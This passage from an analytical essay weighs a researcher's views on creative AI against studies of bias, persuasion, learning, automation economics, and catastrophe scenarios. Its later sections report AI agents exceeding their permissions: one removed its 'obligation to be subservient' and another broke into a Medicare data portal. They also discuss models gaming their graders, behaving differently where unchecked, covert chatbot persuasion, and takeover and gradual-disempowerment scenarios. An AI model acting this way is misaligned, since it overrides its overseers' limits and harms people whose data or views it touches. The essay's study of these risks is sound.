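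"Exposure leads to belief," Ackerman told Voice of the People, and the case for urgency depends heavily on that claim. Sim and colleagues tested it for brilliance bias in three experiments with 1,881 people. Participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They chose prompts from a menu and saw four pictures for each, and the researchers controlled how many showed women. Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people sort words when "men" and "brilliance" share a key than when "women" and "brilliance" do.

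Stereotyped pictures did not increase the bias compared with pictures of neutral things such as books and birds. Pictures that reversed the stereotypes reduced it, while an even mix of women and men had no significant effect. The bias was already strong, and one short session may not be enough to strengthen it. People who used image generators more often were more openly sexist, but this correlation doesn't show that the images made them so.

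An earlier experiment with Google image results seems to support Ackerman more clearly. People who saw stereotyped results favored men more in hiring decisions than people who saw less stereotyped results, though the difference could have arisen because the second group became fairer. On this evidence, biased models probably do some of their harm by replacing pictures that would have weakened a prejudice.

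Her two aims, to fix bias and to learn from it, can also conflict. Once Midjourney corrected its Hanukkah pictures, nobody could use them to study what the model had absorbed. Companies could serve both aims by correcting the product and giving researchers access to the uncorrected model.

### Money and the replacement of workers

Ackerman attributes the recent progress in AI mainly to investment. "The big leap is size and money," she told Super Data Science. In her account, OpenAI persuaded Microsoft to pay for a much bigger model, and more money then went into the marketing that made it famous. That explanation gives too little credit to new ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and no amount of money would have turned the random forests in her early melody program into ChatGPT. But building such large models did require sums that few organizations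 could raise, which gave investors a large say in what AI is for.

Many companies want AI to replace workers. Ackerman warns that "the entire economy collapses" without human workers. Her warning assumes that AI becomes good and cheap enough to do nearly all paid work, that each firm gains by adopting it, that wages pay for most of what firms sell, and that no other spending makes up for the loss when wages disappear.

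Suppose 1,000 firms each pay $1 million a year in wages, the workers spend it all evenly across the firms, and AI could do each firm's work for $200,000. If only one firm replaces its workers, it saves $800,000 and loses about $1,000 in sales, its share of what those workers used to spend. If every firm does the same, each still saves $800,000 but loses $1 million in sales, and ends up $200,000 worse off.

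The weak point is the fourth premise. The example assumes that the $200,000 each firm pays for AI disappears, but somebody receives it. If the AI suppliers spend all of it on the firms' products, each firm's sales fall by only $800,000. That equals its savings, so the firms lose nothing, while their former workers have no income.

Economists could add that investment is spending too, so an economy that builds data centers and luxury homes can keep going while most people get poorer. Governments could also tax profits and pay everyone an income. Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income than workers do, which could still cause a slump, but governments and central banks can fight a slump. A permanent collapse is therefore much less likely than Ackerman suggests. Extreme inequality remains possible, and that alone would be reason to worry.

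The first premise is also open to doubt. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, yet displaced farm workers and later generations found other work. Even if AI became better than people at everything, if its supply were limited, it would be used where its advantage was greatest, leaving other jobs to people. But AI might learn the new jobs as quickly as they appear, and the jobs left to people might pay very little.

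Ackerman herself has reason to doubt the first premise, since she believes people are far more capable than machines and that most products designed to replace them fail. One could read her as warning investors that they will lose their money if replacement fails and that everyone will lose if it works. This leaves out the most likely case, in which AI replaces people in some jobs, the firms involved profit, and the economy survives. In that case, an appeal to investors' self-interest has little force.

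### Aims and ownership

Ackerman mostly criticizes large companies for their aims, such as replacing search. She also told Super Data Science that business still relies on "outdated exploitative practices" meant to addict users. She proposed persuading product managers by showing them why collaborative products succeed, and giving up the "incredibly greedy principles" that guide the economy. She did not propose breaking up companies or changing who owns them.

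She has also criticized how investors choose whom to fund. In 2021 she co-wrote a study of gender and racial bias in venture capital, and she told Santa Clara University that investors judge women by their accomplishments and men by their potential. But this criticism is about who receives the money, and fairer funding would leave investors with as much power as before. Her 2026 paper with Alison Pease and Dave Murray-Rust, listed by the Association for Computational Creativity as "God, Servant, Master or Friend?", is about how metaphors shape the way people build and use creative AI. The paper suggests she still expects much from changing how people think about the technology.

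In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, calls AI "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". It argues that bigger models benefit the companies that already control the data, computers and talent. It also says people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, whatever the merits of ChatGPT. It sees promise in antitrust law, citing the cases in which the US government proved that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising.

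If Google released a songwriting tool just like LyricStudio, Ackerman would have little to object to in its design. AI Now would still object that one company could change the tool, raise its price or withdraw it, and that musicians would have no say.

Maximilian Kasy, an Oxford economist who wrote *The Means of Prediction*, takes a position between theirs. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), he defined AI as automated decision-making to maximize some measurable reward, and said the main question is who picks that reward. Like Ackerman, he cares about what companies build AI to do, but he doesn't expect persuasion to change them. An engineer at Facebook may sincerely want to protect teenagers' mental health, but the company still has to sell ads. Kasy would first require companies to disclose what their systems maximize. He would then let the people affected debate the goal and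 perhaps make binding decisions about it, in forums such as Ireland's citizens' councils, where 100 randomly chosen people deliberated on abortion and same-sex marriage.

His answer to the problem of incentives is stronger than Ackerman's, because a rule can bind every firm at once, though disclosure would work better for some systems than for others. The public would learn a good deal from "We maximize ad clicks," but little about a chatbot from "We maximize our raters' approval," because the narrowing Ackerman complains of comes partly from tastes the raters may not know they have.

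Public control would not necessarily produce the AI Ackerman wants. When Sim and colleagues asked people how image generators should show women and men at work, most wanted pictures that matched the real workforce or were more evenly balanced. Fewer than 5% chose pictures that reversed gender stereotypes, the only kind that had reduced bias in the experiments.

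## Human agency, control and her relation to warnings of catastrophe

Ackerman's complaints about AI all concern human agency, people's ability to form their own aims, judge for themselves and act on both. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) reviewed 134 papers and separated agency from control. They associate agency with starting something intentionally, and control with the commands and settings used to carry out that intention. A songwriter with a dozen sliders can have plenty of control and still let the machine decide what her song is about. Ackerman worries mostly about people giving up this kind of decision.

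### Trust and persuasion

Ackerman recommends a healthy distrust of AI. She told Super Data Science that it would "curtail a lot of the risks", for example by stopping people from blindly following a chatbot's advice on personal problems.

But AI can change people's minds even when they don't treat it as an oracle. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with either an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another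 experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Since a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, a skeptic checking every claim would have had about 23 seconds for each. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. This supports Ackerman's emphasis on design, because a slower, briefer chatbot would leave people more time to think.

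General doubt also doesn't help people identify which claims to distrust. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. Suppose a chatbot makes nine true claims and one false one, and a wary user believes each half as strongly as she otherwise would. She halves the damage from the false claim but also loses half the benefit of the nine true ones.

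*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) is the closest test of "healthy distrust". In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short warning before chatting with an AI that tried to change their political views. The warning said that language models make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively. It reduced the change in participants' views by 48%. Telling participants which side the AI would argue made no significant further difference.

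Participants' general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warning probably worked by alerting them to a motive. Ackerman usually gives a different reason for doubt, that no system is perfect. Because the warning mentioned both errors and motives, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that merely labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. Halving the effect is a good result for one paragraph of text, but participants read the warning just before the conversation, and daily users might soon stop noticing it.

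Persuasion may also be rarer in ordinary use than these experiments suggest. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

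The secret campaign had few chances to work. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this rarity explains only part of the gap between the secret campaign and open persuasion. The secret instruction increased the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the campaign's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people. That is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, because a passing mention of a policy is much less persuasive than a sustained argument for it.

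The users the campaign targeted trusted the chatbot about as much as other users did, so distrust can't explain why the campaign had so little effect. They did rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. People who had trusted it beforehand moved more than those who hadn't (0.060 against 0.021), as Ackerman would expect, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

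Ackerman's example of a person asking for advice on a personal problem may be more dangerous than this experiment implies. The user raises the subject herself and stays on it, much as in the open conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on political views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but the effect may not fade for a person who quits her job on a chatbot's advice.

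### Harm without a conversation

A user's distrust does not protect them against AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, for example by browsing websites and running code. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, September 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework. In one, an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient". A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical", yet it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

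*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". People whose records are in such a system may never have used a chatbot, so advice on interpreting its answers can't help them.

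Ackerman's principle could still help if the companies that run agents adopted it. A company that distrusted its own agent would give it access only to what the task required and monitor what it did. Customers and the public can't easily check whether a company does this, so regulators should be involved rather than leaving it to companies' good habits alone.

### Skill without the tool

Ackerman also wants AI to leave people more capable even when they aren't using it, as she says LyricStudio does for songwriters. According to the notes on her AI-Curious interview, collaborative AI can "measurably raise human creative ability" in a way that lasts.

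Amit Zoran, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that AI lets people make sophisticated works without the learning and personal change that mastering an art used to require. Neuroscience News' *Why AI Cannot Replace the Transformative Power of Human Creativity* (2026) describes this "decoupling thesis". For example, a painter who spent years learning to mix colors also learned to see differently. Zoran's argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it explains why a better song is not enough for Ackerman if the songwriter has learned nothing.

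Experiments that later take the AI away have had mixed results. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave 1,100 people creative-thinking tasks. Some received direct answers from a language model, some received guidance from one that acted as a coach, and others worked alone. The help could improve people's work while they had it, but the researchers concluded that it may hinder their creativity when they later work alone.

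*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Those who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse on an exam taken without it than students who had practiced without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Both versions used GPT-4, so this is good evidence for Ackerman's view that design matters. It is weaker evidence for her claim about LyricStudio, because the study tested mathematics rather than songwriting, and avoiding harm to students' skills is less than improving them.

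In a third test, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to teach 43 of the debaters to match the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then argued again without its help. Their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, an improvement that could be due to chance. World-class debaters have less room to improve than a novice songwriter. Still, they had clearly changed how they argued without becoming measurably more persuasive, so a songwriter's impression that LyricStudio has changed her writing doesn't show whether the writing has improved.

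### Are people still more capable than machines?

In November 2025, Ackerman told Super Data Science that people are "way more capable than machines are today" and far from the limits of human intellect. She said that people on certain psychedelics can imagine pictures and videos faster than image generators make them. She traced the belief in AI far smarter than people to science fiction.

This has not held up as a general claim about intellectual ability. In November 2026, a year after the interview, an AI research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. It found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg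 and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. The AI lost its lead when the researchers slowed it down, but speed is part of its ability.

Her appeal to science fiction doesn't support her argument either, because a belief that began in fiction can still turn out to be true. Novelists wrote about trips to the moon long before engineers built the rockets.

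Part of her claim still holds. A machine that outdoes people at mathematics or argument may still be worse at many other things, and its success does not limit what people can learn. It can also be wrong. Some of the models in the persuasion experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate. Her warning about trust becomes more important as AI improves, because people find it hard to keep doubting a system that is usually right.

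Ackerman's reassurance is harder to defend. She expects people and machines to "move forward in tandem", which requires people to keep adding something the machines lack. People kept playing chess and improving after computers overtook them, but nobody needs a grandmaster to correct a computer's moves. If software becomes superhuman at songwriting, people may still write songs for pleasure, but fewer may be able to earn a living from it.

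### Building brains that nobody fully controls

Ackerman starts from much the same premise about control as people who warn of AI catastrophe. While discussing regulation, she told Super Data Science that developers are "building brains" and can't tell them exactly what to do, so "the control is quite limited". She compared this to having a child. Elsewhere in the interview, she defended hallucination as a form of imagination and wanted people to let go of the idea of constant control and precision, but she wasn't asking companies to supervise dangerous systems less.

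The comparison with a child is accurate for training. Parents influence a child through examples and approval without specifying each of the child's beliefs, and developers train models in a broadly similar way. Good parents also try to pass on good values. The show notes for AI and You, another podcast that interviewed Ackerman, mention her hope for AI built around "compassion and ethical stewardship".

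But a child is weak for years while her parents get to know her, and she shares the basic needs and feelings of the people around her. Nobody can make a million copies of her overnight. If she turns out badly, other people and the law can usually stop her. Parents also want a child to become independent eventually, but it is far from clear that anyone should want this for a powerful AI system.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from limited control of AI. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, said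 at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control.

Ackerman's complaint about bland chatbots has a similar source, since raters who prefer the familiar also reward something other than what people want. But blandness is easier to notice, because anyone can see that a lyric is dull. A model that has learned to satisfy its graders may look best where people check it and do something else where they don't.

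Christiano's three-year figure is an expert's judgment, not a measurement. The OpenAI incidents are evidence that agents sometimes exceed what people allow them to do, which is much less serious than a takeover. Christiano's argument also depends on systems becoming capable enough to resist correction. Ackerman is relaxed about limited control partly because she thinks people are far ahead of machines, so the 2026 results weaken her case here too.

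She and the Future of Life Institute nevertheless worry about many of the same things. The Institute's 2026 projects include a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and a campaign called "Protect What's Human". That fall, its podcast released episodes on the race to replace people, on machines that encourage people to become attached to them, and on losing control of swarms of rogue bots. Ackerman shares the concerns of the first two episodes, but the third covers a danger that better creative tools would do little to prevent.

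### Losing influence gradually

Her concerns fit better with a different kind of catastrophe, in which people lose influence without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

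If AI does the work instead, that reason disappears, and deliberate steering gets harder too. A strike has little force when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and people without wages have little to spend. Firms that insist on human decisions fall behind those that don't. The winners can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. In the mildest version, people stay comfortable but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worst version, they can't afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues call a permanent loss of this kind an existential catastrophe.

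They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough. An AI accountant that follows every instruction still takes away a human accountant's job, and with it some of her bargaining power.

Much of what Ackerman criticizes could be an early stage of this process, including investors' plans to replace workers and users' habit of leaving their judgments to a chatbot. Tools that need a songwriter would also preserve some of the dependence on humans that Kulveit and colleagues think protects people. But she expects products that replace people to fail because users get bored with them, while Kulveit and colleagues expect such products to win because they become cheaper and better. Boredom is a real obstacle for a hobby app, but a company can automate its accounting whether or not its accountants enjoy the software.

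The two accounts also differ about culture. Ackerman fears that it will become more uniform. Kulveit and colleagues see ideas as competing to spread, and argue that very harmful ones have tended to die out because they ruined the communities that held them. AI systems that create ideas and pass them on could remove this limit. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This process could make culture more extreme instead of blander, and more adventurous AI might speed it up.

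Kulveit and colleagues have a counterpart to healthy distrust, the "cultural antibodies" that they say societies develop against new dangers, as people slowly did with mass spam and online radicalization. But they fear that AI will produce new dangers faster than people can learn to resist them. Orchinik and Rand's warning is mildly encouraging here, since it took effect within minutes.

The theory has its own weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to question because a society with failing institutions might struggle to build data centers and chip factories. Governments also don't always neglect people whose work they don't need. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s without abandoning its citizens, partly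 because it was already a stable democracy when the money arrived. If that comparison holds, people would need to secure their political power before AI takes over most of the work, and a songwriting tool that respects its users can help only a little with that.
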